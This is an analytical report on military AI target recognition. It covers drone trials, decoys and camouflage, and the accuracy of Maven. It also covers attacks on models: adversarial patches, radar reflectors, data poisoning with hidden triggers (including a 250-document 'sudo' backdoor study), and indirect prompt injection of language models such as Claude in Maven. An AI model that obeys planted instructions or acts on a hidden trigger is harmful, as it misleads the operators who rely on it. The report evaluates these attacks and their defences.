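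Those results are only partly about AI. The Defense Post's *Ukraine, Germany Pause Further Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Technical Issues* reports that the catapult had mechanical faults and that some drones lacked the components for terminal guidance, midcourse navigation and visual target acquisition. A drone without terminal guidance depends on its radio link. The trial showed that Helsing had not delivered a complete, reliable weapon, but it couldn't test how well the missing software would have coped with jamming.

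Citing a second leaked document, the German newspaper WELT reported that the HX-2 had hit its target in five of 14 cases, or 36 per cent, and that the misses mostly had nothing to do with Russian air defences (Militarnyi's *WELT*). The causes included unstable video, limited target acquisition and touch controls that forced operators into risky manoeuvres. With only 14 attempts, the result is statistically compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from about 13 to 65 per cent.

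Helsing (2026) called the Bloomberg report misleading. It said the HX-2 had scored at or very close to 100 per cent in military tests in Germany, the UK and Kenya, that Ukraine had approved it for front-line use, and that the unit that tested it had requested more than 1,000 additional drones. It also dismissed Bloomberg's main source as "unapproved and unverified" (The Defense Post's *Helsing Disputes Reports Ukraine Paused HX-2 Drone Orders*). Both sides could be right about their own tests, because the tests in those three countries did not reproduce the jamming and weather of the Donbas.

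DW's report from the front, published in July 2026, is the most direct account because its reporter accompanied a crew. The HX-2's motor failed at the first launch attempt, and cloud ended the next flight. On a later mission in better weather, which the reporter did not attend, the crew hit a truck and showed video of the strike. Their commander praised the drone's speed but said that, like most drones, it was vulnerable to electronic warfare. Helsing told DW that too few HX-2s had flown at the front for a fundamental assessment of their wartime performance. It did not answer when asked in late April about the current hit rate.

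Helsing's earlier and simpler HF-1 has a longer combat record. It also did badly at first, but the company responded to the crews' complaints. The unit's senior sergeant says the HF-1 has since hit more than 50 per cent of its targets around Pokrovsk.

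## Assessing target recognition against camouflage and decoys

A drone that can fly through jamming still wastes its warhead if its software has locked onto an inflatable tank. Camouflage and decoys are among the oldest countermeasures, and an army can use them without knowing how the enemy's software works. How well recognition software performs against them depends on how it classifies objects in an image as targets and how many harmless objects it has to examine.

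### How scores become detections

A recognition model gives each possible object in an image a score, usually between 0 and 1, for every category it was trained to recognize. Whoever sets up the system chooses a threshold, and the software reports only objects that score above it. According to CSIS, the Maven Smart System displays each detection inside a yellow box, and an analyst is responsible for checking the label.

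Suppose a model gives a tank in the open a score of 0.92, an inflatable tank 0.80, a truck under netting 0.35 and a boulder 0.20. With a threshold of 0.5, it reports both the real tank and the inflatable one but misses the truck. A threshold of 0.3 would detect the truck, but over a large area it would also report every shed and tractor that scores between 0.3 and 0.5. A threshold of 0.85 would exclude the inflatable tank, but also any real tank in deep shadow.

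Camouflage nets and paint break up the edges and textures that the model learned, so real targets get lower scores and some are missed. Decoys cause false detections because the model gives these worthless objects high scores. When an enemy uses both, the scores of real targets and decoys move closer together until no threshold separates them well.

### Why most detections can be wrong

In the earlier example of a search for missile launchers, false alarms outnumbered real detections, and decoys make that ratio worse. Suppose an area contains 10,000 objects, of which 50 are targets, and the software flags 90 per cent of the targets and 1 per cent of everything else. It produces 45 true detections and about 100 false ones, so 31 per cent of its detections are correct. If the enemy adds 100 decoys and the software flags 60 per cent of them, only 22 per cent of its detections are correct. If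 netting then halves the number of real targets it finds, that figure drops to 12 per cent, and the software misses more than half the targets.

Moving the threshold helps less against decoys than against ordinary clutter. The rates in this table are hypothetical.

| Threshold | Real targets found, of 50 | Share of detections that are right | Same share after the enemy adds 100 decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
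| Low (flags 98% of targets, 5% of other objects, 75% of decoys) | 49 | 9% | 8% |
| Medium (90%, 1%, 60%) | 45 | 31% | 22% |
| High (70%, 0.1%, 45%) | 35 | 78% | 39% |

The high threshold removes nearly all the boulders and sheds, but 45 of the 55 remaining false detections are decoys, because a good decoy scores almost as high as a real vehicle. The high threshold also results in 15 missed targets instead of five. A low threshold may suit an analyst who has time to check every detection, but it would be reckless on a drone that attacks whatever it detects.

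Sellers often quote a single error rate, which can mean very different things. CSIS gives a false-positive rate of 1.6 per cent for Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that identifies drones and missiles by sound. This could mean that 1.6 per cent of Zvook's alerts are wrong, which would be excellent, or that 1.6 per cent of all harmless sounds set off an alert, in which case cars and birds would cause many false alarms.

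### Combining visual, infrared and radar data

An ordinary camera records shape and colour, an infrared camera records heat, and a radar records how strongly surfaces reflect radio waves. An inflatable tank may look convincing in a photograph, but it has no warm engine, and it returns a weak radar echo unless its maker adds metal. Netting that hides a truck from a camera may not hide its heat. To defeat all three sensors, the enemy needs decoys with heaters and reflectors, and covers that block heat and radar as well as light. These cost more and take longer to set up.

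Some equipment already supports this kind of cross-check. The thermal camera on Skydio's X10D drone helps an operator judge whether a vehicle has run recently or is abandoned. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took over much of Maven's image recognition. Its director at the time, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, told Defense One (2025) that "you need to have layers" of data to distinguish an enemy from anyone else.

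The rule for combining sensors matters as much as having them. Suppose an infrared sensor flags 90 per cent of targets, 30 per cent of decoys and 1 per cent of other objects, and that its errors are independent of the camera's. The last column shows the results if netting halves the camera's chance of finding a target but doesn't affect the infrared sensor.

| The software reports an object if | Targets found, of 50 | Decoys accepted, of 100 | Other false detections | Share right | Netted targets found, of 50 |
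|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the camera flags it | 45 | 60 | 100 | 22% | 22.5 |
| both sensors flag it | 40.5 | 18 | 1 | 68% | 20.3 |
| either sensor flags it | 49.5 | 72 | 198 | 15% | 47.3 |

Requiring both sensors to agree filters out most decoys but misses vehicles hidden under camouflage nets. Accepting a detection from either sensor finds those vehicles but lets in more decoys. Software that weighs both sensors' scores together can do better than either rule, though it can't eliminate the trade-off.

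The example also overstates how well the sensors would perform. A civilian lorry has a warm engine and looks like a military one, so the two sensors will often make the same mistake. A real launcher that has stood all night with its engine off may be as cold as a dummy. Both sensors must also observe the same place at nearly the same time, which is difficult for a cheap attack drone that carries one camera.

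### Accuracy in the field

Most public figures for recognition in the field concern Maven. York (2024), in *NYT*, an article for the Kyiv Independent, relayed the best-known ones from Bloomberg, which reported that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and 30 per cent in snow. These figures are for software from 2024 or earlier, so they don't show how today's Maven compares with an analyst.

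The newest published figures come from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of the book, reports that the models' success rate fell from 70 per cent in Afghanistan to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of yellow dust. In Ukraine the algorithms struggled with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. The review doesn't date these results, so they may be no more recent than the 2024 figures. The results fit Shaya's laboratory finding that networks partly learn the ground around a vehicle, and none of the drops required enemy deception.

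The review also reports that Maven still made ten false detections per square kilometre long after its deployment in Ukraine. At that rate, it would make 7,000 false detections over 700 square kilometres, the area that analysts had to search in one US Army test. If that area also held 260 real targets, about as many potential targets as Maven found for Ukraine on one day in 2022, fewer than 4 per cent of its detections would be correct even if it found every target.

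The Army test, from about 2021, helps explain why forces use such software anyway. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan of the 18th Airborne Corps said that the AI alone reached 44 per cent precision, so more than half its detections were wrong, while analysts alone reached about 85 per cent. When analysts used the AI to decide where to look, they exceeded 95 per cent and finished in about one hour instead of more than five (Air & Space Forces Magazine). They no longer had to search mostly empty ground, and they discarded the software's mistakes. These figures come from an officer's spoken summary of a single test, and he didn't mention decoys.

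An average can also hide absurd errors. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites about 80 per cent accuracy a week into the first combat trials. Manson writes that software from the same period labelled clouds as flying school buses and, a year later in Afghanistan, labelled trees as people. Both accounts could be accurate if most of the footage was easy to classify.

More recent official and expert statements are far more confident. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* credits Maven with improving its models to "meet or exceed" human performance in detection, classification and tracking. *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), from the US think tank Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), calls computer vision mature and blames slow adoption by institutions. SCSP bases its case on two tasks, spotting changes from a known baseline and following objects over time. Software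 may well be ready for both when nobody is using deception, but a new dummy launcher is also a change from the baseline, and a real launcher that never leaves its tunnel produces no change to detect.

Training can also teach a model the wrong distinction. A US Army division spent a week training models to label old vehicles on a firing range as tanks, as its commander explained in ExecutiveGov's *Army Deploys AI to Identify Tanks in Next-Gen C2 Prototype Experiments*. This made sense for an exercise in which the wrecks were the targets, but a high score there would not show that the software can tell a working tank from a destroyed one. In combat, the same training could lead troops to fire on wrecks.

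### Disguises aimed at software

Russia has tried at least two disguises that make more sense against software than against people. One is placing car tyres on the wings of aircraft, which observers first saw in the autumn of 2023 on Russian Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers at Engels-2 air base, which Ukrainian drones had attacked many times. Some missiles compare a stored picture of the target with what their sensor records as they approach. Tyres change the aircraft's outline and texture, which makes the match poorer.

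Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, called tyres a "classic unclassified example" of the problem, saying that many computer vision models have difficulty identifying a plane with tyres on its wings (The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*). Her remark is good evidence that tyres can fool recognition models, but it doesn't show that they have saved a bomber. RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster, likewise writes only that they "could" trick a missile.

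Zebra stripes appeared on Russian military vehicles in 2026. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, explains in *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, 2026) that they exploit distribution shift. The paint doesn't hide a truck from a human pilot and may make it easier to notice. That limits its value because people still fly the drones remotely, as *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, 2026) points out.

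Humphreys expects any particular pattern to work only briefly, until developers retrain their models on thousands of images of painted vehicles. How long that takes depends on how fast they can collect the images. A single Maven algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images. Ukrainian companies use smaller models and datasets, and the Zvook team needs about a week to gather enough recordings of a new drone. If gathering images of striped trucks took as long, each new pattern would protect them for a week or two. A pattern on only a few trucks might work for longer, because drones would seldom photograph it. There appears to be no public count of striped trucks that drones failed to recognise, so the real effect is unknown.

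Russia and Ukraine both frequently use inflatable tanks and false artillery positions, which confuse human operators as well as recognition algorithms, according to CSIS. The finding doesn't include the rate at which either side's software classifies dummies as real equipment, which the base-rate calculation requires.

The United States and Israel used a similar deception against human analysts before their first strikes on Iran. Ynet's *Not just missiles and jets* describes inflatable aircraft, camouflage nets and staged movements of armoured vehicles, all meant to mislead Iranians studying satellite images. The account makes the intention clear, but it is much harder for outsiders to establish what the Iranian analysts concluded.

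### Counting destroyed launchers in Iran

Decoys can mislead an attacker even after a strike, because the attacker may count them as kills. US intelligence reportedly found that Iran had deployed large numbers of decoys, including dummy missile launchers, and analysts couldn't tell how many of the launchers hit were real (Zambian Observer's *U.S. Intelligence*). The Pentagon claimed strikes on more than 11,000 targets in five weeks, but officials cautioned that the real damage might be smaller than they had first assessed (i24NEWS's *Iran retains significant missile capability despite weeks of US-led strikes*). Both outlets relay New York Times reporting, so they are one source, and outsiders can't check it against the intelligence.

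Estimates of how many launchers survive an attack depend heavily on how many of the destroyed targets were dummies. Suppose a country starts with 300 real launchers and the attacker destroys 200 objects that look like launchers. If 10 per cent of those objects were dummies, 120 real launchers survive, but if half were dummies, 200 survive, which is two-thirds more. The strike footage would look much the same in both cases.

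Other evidence could narrow the range, but each kind has a weakness. Burning fuel or a second explosion suggests a real launcher, although an unfuelled one may produce neither. The Pentagon pointed to a decline in the rate of Iranian missile fire, but Iran may have been holding missiles back, which i24NEWS describes as a deliberate strategy to preserve its strike capability. Iranian crews could also reopen bunkers and silos within hours of a strike, so a correct damage report could soon be out of date.

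As well as using decoys, Iran dispersed its launchers and moved them between sites, people familiar with Western intelligence assessments said in The Spokesman-Review's *Iran has limited the impact of US strikes, intelligence says*. The same article quotes an on-the-record US Defense Intelligence Agency assessment that Iran "retains thousands of missiles and one-way attack UAVs". That supports the view that much of the arsenal survived, but it doesn't separate the effect of decoys from that of dispersal and deep tunnels. US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, by contrast, said the campaign had made Iran's military "combat ineffective for years to come".

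None of these accounts shows that AI chose the dummies as targets. An analyst, a recognition model or an old list of sites could have supplied any of these targets. The accounts do document that people could not be sure afterwards what they had hit. Automated damage assessment would have the same problem if it used the same images. It could also make later errors more likely if staff added images of dummies to the training data as confirmed launchers.

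### Faked and unconfirmed Iranian decoys

The most widely shared evidence of Iranian decoys is false. Videos of an inflating Iranian tank spread with claims that Iran had bought the dummies from China or owned 900,000 of them. The National identified the footage as an AI fake, but noted that real inflatable tanks exist and that armies have probably used some in Ukraine. Another image supposedly showed an air strike on the painted outline of an aircraft. According to a report on SpaceWar, the image carried nonsensical coordinates, and the news agency AFP found an invisible watermark from Google's AI tools in it.

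Other cases remain open. On 4 March the Israeli military published a video of a strike on what it called an Iranian Mi-17 helicopter, which some viewers thought was a decoy. SEE Check's *Image of Painted Iranian Aircraft Strike Was Created Using AI* found no official confirmation of this. In July Press TV's *Empty crates, decoys and desperation* (2026) claimed that US strike footage showed attacks on empty crates, abandoned boats and decoys. Press TV is Iranian state media, and Iran benefits if people believe that American weapons are hitting worthless targets.

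Iranian claims of successful deception and American claims of destruction are both harder to check without the commercial satellite images that independent analysts would normally use. Jeremy Binnie of the defence intelligence company Janes told The National that the US government had in effect told imagery providers not to release pictures of the region related to the war.

### Whether software sees through decoys better than people

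CSIS lists among its key findings that AI-powered software counters decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human eye. It reasons that software doesn't tire and picks up subtle distinctions that people miss. Yet the same study calls decoys and camouflage one of the most pressing challenges for target recognition, and says that AI on Ukrainian drones is still limited to basic recognition and tracking. The key finding therefore seems to describe what a well-trained model could do more than what the drones have achieved.

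There is some evidence that software can recognise targets better than human analysts. Shortly before one US drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view, and Maven later found him in the same video in less than a second. Software can also compare heat and radar data that a person looking at an ordinary image doesn't have. If developers have collected many pictures of a particular type of dummy, they can train a model to recognise small faults in its shape, and the model may well identify that type better than a tired analyst would.

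But noticing a shepherd tests attention, whereas a decoy is built to be noticed, and the analyst has to judge what it is. People were much better at this than the software in the 2021 and 2024 comparisons. They can also use knowledge that isn't in the picture, such as whether a tank could have reached that field without leaving tracks. A new kind of dummy or paint scheme increases people's advantage until developers retrain the model. The public evidence makes the CSIS claim plausible for known decoys viewed through several sensors, but the claim is unproven as a general rule.

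A fair test would show software and analysts the same images, containing a known mix of working vehicles, wrecks and dummies, and count how many dummies each accepted. It should also test analysts working with the software, because decoys could reduce the benefit that the Army found in 2021. Suppose the software accepts 60 of 100 dummies. An analyst who judges those 60 on different evidence and rejects half would let 30 through, but one who relies on the same convincing outline in the same picture could accept nearly all of them.

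## Assessing attacks on the model and its data

An inflatable tank can fool both people and software because it looks like a real one. Other attacks exploit the way software learns and calculates, so they can make it misidentify a truck that a person would still recognize. To judge how exposed a system is, a buyer needs to know who could reach the model, its training data or its inputs.

| Attack | What the attacker must reach | Likely effect |
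|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | The scene in front of the sensor, and either the model or a good imitation of it for designing the change | The software misses or mislabels a target |
| Poisoned training data | Images, labels or documents that developers use for training or retraining | Lower accuracy, or a hidden fault that a trigger sets off |
| Computing exhaustion | The stream of data going into the system | Late or missing results |
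| Planted text | Any source the system reads | A false summary, or a model that follows the enemy's instructions |

### How an adversarial example works

The standard formula describes the attacker's aim:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), while keeping ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original image, y is its correct label and f is the model. The attacker adds a change δ to the image. L measures how wrong the model's answer is, and ε limits the size of the change. In a common version, no pixel may change by more than ε.

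Tiny changes to an image can have a large effect if they all push the model's score in the same direction. Suppose a simple model multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of either 0.01 or -0.01 and adds up the results. If each pixel's brightness changes by 0.02 in a random direction, most of the changes cancel out and the total typically moves by about 0.02. If an attacker chooses the directions so that every change pushes the total the same way, it moves by 2, a hundred times as much.

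An enemy outdoors can put a printed pattern, or patch, on or beside a vehicle, but he can't adjust the pixels inside a drone's camera. The same patch therefore has to work in every frame, so its designers maximise the model's average error over many simulated distances, angles and kinds of light. Printers can't reproduce every colour, lenses blur fine detail, and distance removes still more of the pattern. With the 640-pixel drone camera in the earlier example, a patch 1.2 metres wide spans about four pixels at 100 metres and less than one at 500.

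### Printed patterns seen from the air

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, measured how much of a patch's effect remains outdoors. They attacked YOLOv3, an older but widely used detector, and assumed the attacker had full access to it. They designed one pattern for a car's roof and another for strips on the ground around the car. They printed both on paper and filmed cars from about 40 metres above a street and 60 metres above a car park.

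On screen, the strips worked better, reducing the detector's confidence that an object was present to 14 per cent of its normal level, compared with 27 per cent for the roof pattern. Outdoors, the roof pattern worked better, reducing confidence in street tests to between 20 and 34 per cent of normal, even on moving cars, while the strips reduced it only to 43 per cent in one test and 75 per cent in another. From 60 metres, the roof pattern reduced confidence to 21 per cent of normal in shade but only to 75 per cent in sunlight. If a car normally scores 0.9 and the reporting threshold is 0.5, the software would miss it in shade, where it would score 0.19, but report it in sunlight, where it would score 0.67.

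On screen, covering the roof with a random pattern cut the detector's mean average precision, a combined score for finding and labelling objects, from 56 to 20 per cent, and the optimised pattern cut it to 6 per cent. Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to optimisation, but on this measure the random pattern alone produced 36 points of the 50-point drop. Any claim about an adversarial patch needs a comparison with a random pattern, because an enemy can make a random pattern without knowing anything about the model.

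*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, describes an earlier outdoor test in which the attack was less successful. The researchers attached patches to a Jeep and filmed it in high desert from a drone flying at up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They tested three detectors and again gave the attacker full knowledge of them. The patches reduced detection to nearly zero on screen, but in the desert they stopped working once the drone rose above roughly 100 feet (30 metres), because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

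Woo and Lee measured an effect at 60 metres, so 30 metres isn't a general limit. The two teams used different cameras, patches and detectors, and lowering a detector's confidence is easier than making it miss a car. For a given patch, the number of pixels it fills in the image is a better guide to its effect than altitude is.

A moving target also gives the software many chances to recognise it. Zhang and colleagues calculated that even a patch with a 99 per cent success rate would let the software identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds in video of 30 frames a second, often enough to build a track. The calculation assumes that errors in different frames are independent. But neighbouring frames look nearly the same, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next, and the gaps between detections could be much longer.

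### Infrared and radar

Printed colours do little against an infrared camera, so early attacks used light bulbs or heating films, which need a power supply and careful control, as *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) points out. Fixed heat patterns also drift and lose their sharp edges. *AdvDyn* (2026) describes an array of 24 panels meant to avoid this by electrically changing how strongly they radiate heat without changing temperature. *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026) reports physical tests in which shaped patches hid people better than existing methods did. It also finds that earlier studies measured success inconsistently, so their headline rates are a poor basis for comparison.

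The radar evidence comes from simulation. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, placed virtual corner reflectors, metal shapes that send radar waves back towards their source, on and around military vehicles. When the attacker didn't know the radar's viewing angle, four reflectors in optimised positions fooled the recognition model 69 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for random positions. Eight optimised reflectors raised the rate to 82 per cent. An attacker who knew the exact angle could reach 99 per cent with one reflector.

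The simulation leaves out radar shadows and some reflections between the vehicle and the metal. The attacker would also have to estimate the radar's specifications, place each reflector precisely and realign them if the vehicle moved. Lemeire and colleagues say nobody has physically demonstrated such an attack on a synthetic aperture radar system.

Zhang and colleagues ran a simpler simulation with a one-foot reflector at the centre of each vehicle. The reflectors cut the detector's mean average precision from 57 to 32 per cent, but retraining on images with reflectors restored it to 56. Reflectors also appear as bright spots in a radar image, so they may draw an analyst's attention to a vehicle that would otherwise have been overlooked.

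### How much secrecy helps

An attacker without access to a model can train an imitation of it and design the attack against the imitation. Zhang and colleagues tested how much this disadvantages the attacker, using a small network that classified everyday pictures and allowing the attacker to change every pixel.

| What the attacker knows | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 73% |
| Neither the training data nor the design | 18% |
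| The training data only | 16% |
| The design only | 15% |
| Both, but not the trained model's internal values | 10% |
| Everything | 8% |

Keeping everything secret saved only ten percentage points of accuracy, and the model was useless in every case. A secret military model might do better, because an enemy's training images would probably differ more from the real ones than they did in this test. Imitations also vary in quality. In Lemeire and colleagues' simulation, attacks designed on one radar model worked even better on a second model, at 77 per cent, but most other pairings did worse. Secrecy slows attackers and makes their success less certain, but a buyer shouldn't accept it as the only protection.

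### Poisoned data and hidden triggers

Poisoning happens before the system reaches the field. An attacker who can alter training images or labels may make the model less accurate overall, which an ordinary accuracy test can reveal. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. The National Academies warn that attackers can plant a backdoor without changing any labels, so checking the labels would not reveal it.

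Testers can't try every possible trigger. A black-and-white pattern of ten by ten squares has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible versions. A poisoned model could score the same as a clean one on a test set of 10,000 ordinary images.

An enemy is most likely to reach the model through data or software from outside the force. Developers often start from public datasets and open-source code, and an enemy could tamper with either. Retraining on battlefield images gives the enemy another opportunity. Outdated records can do similar harm without any attacker.

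Poisoning a language model may take surprisingly few documents. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic needed only 250 to make models produce gibberish whenever the word "sudo" appeared. Larger models didn't need more poisoned documents. An attacker would still have to get the documents into the training data, and making a model produce gibberish is easier than training it to overlook a particular missile brigade, for example.

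### Inputs that exhaust computing power

An attacker can also delay the model's answers until they are too late, even if they are still correct. Many image networks do the same amount of calculation for every picture, but the software that tracks the detected objects has more work when there are more of them. Suppose a drone's chip needs 20 milliseconds to run the network and another 0.1 milliseconds for each possible object, and the camera delivers a frame every 33 milliseconds. With 50 possible objects, the chip takes 25 milliseconds and keeps up. With 200, it takes 40 milliseconds and has to skip frames.

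Decision-support systems can develop a backlog in the same way. If a system can process 1,000 reports an hour and an enemy's false messages raise the number arriving from 900 to 1,200, the backlog grows by 200 an hour. After six hours, a new report waits 72 minutes. The National Academies list rate limiting, which caps how many inputs each source may send, as one protection. But a cap can also delay genuine reports during a crisis, when many units report at once.

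There is little public evidence about this kind of attack on military systems. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, describes how an enemy could flood decision support with data that the software can't categorise. The experts she consulted considered computing power less vulnerable than data, algorithms or people. They thought an enemy was more likely to blind sensors, spread misinformation, damage undersea cables or spy on suppliers' laboratories. Their opinions aren't measurements, but they give a buyer some reason to consider those attacks first.

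### Text planted for language models

An enemy may be able to influence a language model by writing something the model will read, without entering the network. This matters for the Maven Smart System because operators question it in plain English through Anthropic's language model Claude, according to military and industry sources in CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026).

In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a document or image. A language model receives the operator's question and the retrieved documents together, and it may follow a command in a document as if the operator had typed it. ExecutiveGov reports that researchers used this method to make ChatGPT leak personal data from a Google Drive account.

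False reports can mislead even if they contain no hidden commands. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a building is a headquarters, and that a report calling it one is three times as likely if it is a headquarters as if it isn't. One report raises the probability to 25 per cent. Five independent reports would raise it to 96 per cent, but five copies of the same report should leave it at 25 per cent. If a summary lists five sources as agreeing without showing where they got their information, one planted story could look nearly certain.

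The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts, has tried to get its claims into chatbots' answers. Researchers later found popular chatbots citing its sites, according to ExecutiveGov. Those chatbots are civilian products that search the open web. A classified system that reads only vetted reports would be harder to reach, but military intelligence also includes intercepted messages and captured documents written by the enemy.

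### How practical the attacks are

Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to US forces than academic research implies, largely because ordinary deception is cheaper and often works better. They demonstrated this with software that identifies speakers by voice. A calculated disturbance cut its accuracy from 82 to 70 per cent, but ordinary static cut it to 56 per cent and a lower sampling rate cut it to 32 per cent. The calculated disturbance also stopped working when they played it into a microphone and sent it by radio.

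They also argued that an enemy might need patches the size of football fields to hide something from distant surveillance aircraft. With the same camera, a patch that works up to 100 feet would have to be 250 times as wide to fill as many pixels from 25,000 feet. But surveillance aircraft carry much longer lenses, so this comparison exaggerates the size needed. If a sensor's image is clear enough for a vehicle to be recognised, it may also show a coarse pattern on the roof. Woo and Lee's moving cars carried sheets of just one square metre, although Zhang and colleagues considered roof patches infeasible for mobile vehicles.

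Attack drones get much closer than surveillance aircraft. At 100 km/h, a drone covers the last 30 metres in about 1.1 seconds, and a truck moving at 60 km/h travels 18 metres in that time. If a patch broke the software's lock 30 metres out, the drone might miss the moving truck, but its momentum would probably carry it into a parked one.

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, is less willing to assume that the risk is low. According to its *SABER* (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), the US military has only a limited ability to assess deployed systems for these weaknesses, so the risks "remain largely unknown". The SABER programme is building a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack autonomous ground and air systems that could enter service within one to three years.

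The red team will combine physical changes to the scene, adversarial AI, cyber attacks and electronic warfare. Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, the programme manager, told DARPA that researchers have not fully explored how an enemy could combine such methods to cause real harm. According to AFCEA, a military communications association, four months of planning will precede a nine-month operational exercise. During that exercise, four smaller exercises will set baseline scores for attackers and defenders, and the red team will improve its methods through repeated tests on unmanned ground vehicles.

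SABER is still at an early stage. DARPA awarded BAE Systems a $3.9 million contract in February (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year contract worth $4 million. DARPA appears to have published no results yet. Even good results would not cover planted text, because DARPA (2025) told prospective bidders that the programme would exclude language models.

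Both sides agree that success in a laboratory may not carry over to a battlefield. Zhang and colleagues give good reasons to treat printed patterns as a minor threat to distant surveillance that uses several kinds of sensor. But their study did not cover false detections, attacks from inside the network, single-camera attack drones, poisoned data or planted text, and DARPA's uncertainty is more reasonable on those.

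### What the combat record can show

There appears to be no well-documented case of an enemy using an optimised adversarial pattern, a planted backdoor or a prompt injection against a military system in combat. DARPA says that such attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". The closest examples are the zebra stripes on Russian vehicles and the tyres on Russian bombers. Both are adversarial examples in the broad sense if they were meant to confuse software, but there is no public evidence that anyone optimised either design against a particular model.

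The lack of cases is fairly good evidence that armies don't widely use conspicuous printed patterns. Drones constantly film the front in Ukraine, so somebody would probably have noticed large coloured patches on many vehicles. The lack of cases also fits Zhang and colleagues' view that methods not aimed at the AI are often cheaper, more practical and more effective.

It contains much less about attacks that nobody can see. Suppose recognition software normally misses 40 per cent of vehicles, and an enemy makes 5 per cent of its vehicles invisible to the software. The miss rate rises only to 43 per cent, which a force could easily blame on bad weather. RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, published in September 2026, identifies the difficulty of telling deliberate attacks from ordinary malfunctions as a source of miscalculation, and recommends reviews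 after significant incidents. Armed forces also have good reasons to keep a successful attack secret, whether they carried it out or suffered it.

### Defences and their costs

The National Academies consider ordinary cyber security the first line of defence against many, and probably most, attacks on a model and its data. An intruder who can alter a model's inputs can often do worse damage by other means. Restricting access for security, however, makes it harder for developers to share data and for outsiders to test the system.

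Several defences make the model less accurate. Zhang and colleagues split the training data among three models, so that a force could replace one if an enemy stole it. Each model learned from fewer images, and accuracy under attack fell from 18 per cent to between 10 and 12. Scrambling the pixels before the model received them made attacks much less effective but cut normal accuracy by 20 per cent. Examining each image at several sizes is less damaging, and a patch is unlikely to work at all of them. However, this takes more computing power, which small drones lack.

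Combining sensors helps because a printed patch doesn't change a vehicle's radar echo. The software must also combine their results sensibly. In 2018 an Uber test car with a camera, radar and laser sensors killed a pedestrian in Arizona. During the last 5.6 seconds, its software changed its classification of her at least six times and discarded its record of her earlier movements each time, so it had too little history to predict that she would cross the car's path. A military tracker with the same flaw could lose a vehicle whenever a pattern made its label keep changing. Keeping the track while the label is in doubt prevents this but produces more false tracks.

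The National Academies recommend guarding against hidden triggers with software that monitors the model in use and responds when its performance drops. Testers can plant a harmless backdoor and check whether the monitor detects its activation. A sensitive monitor will also raise false alarms, and crews may start to ignore it.

To guard against planted text, a system can link every statement in a summary to its original source and group reports that share a source. It can also prevent the language model from sending data or changing records without approval. These safeguards give operators more to read and confirm, so the model saves them less time.

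Once a force identifies an attack, it can often retrain the model against that pattern. Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing a fix takes days to weeks and installing it takes hours. They can't reliably estimate how long it takes to notice an attack, because a vehicle that the software misses produces no alert. Analysts therefore need to spot-check images in which the software found nothing, even though this leaves them less time to review the targets it did find.

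## Measuring whether human review keeps pace with machine-generated targets

Even without those spot checks, a decision-support system gives reviewers far more to check. Suppose analysts find 100 targets a day and reviewers can check 300. If software raises the number of proposals to 1,000 a day, review becomes the slowest step and the backlog grows by 700 a day. Commanders can let proposals wait, add reviewers or allow less time for each check. Mobile targets may leave while a proposal waits, and training reviewers takes time, so shortening the checks is the easiest choice during a war.

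### Minutes per target

A rough estimate of the time available needs only three numbers:

minutes per target = reviewers × hours worked × 60 ÷ targets proposed

Twenty reviewers working 12 hours each have a total of 14,400 minutes, which allows 14.4 minutes per target for 1,000 targets and 9.6 minutes per target for 1,500. Colonel Jeff Pickler, who commands the US Army's 2nd Multi-Domain Task Force, expects that forces in Europe might have to process more than 1,500 targets a day. He called this "beyond the human scope" and said the answer lay in AI and automation, according to Dagens.

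Twenty is a realistic size for such a team. CSIS quotes an assessment of US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a 2003 Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff. Tech Brew applies that figure of 20 to the 2026 war with Iran, but it comes from the exercises. There appears to be no public count of the people who reviewed targets in Iran.

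The formula gives an upper limit on review time, because reviewers also take breaks, attend briefings and hand over to the next shift. If two people have to check each target independently, the time for each check falls from 14.4 minutes to 7.2. The target count also has to include proposed targets that reviewers reject, so using the number of strikes can understate the work.

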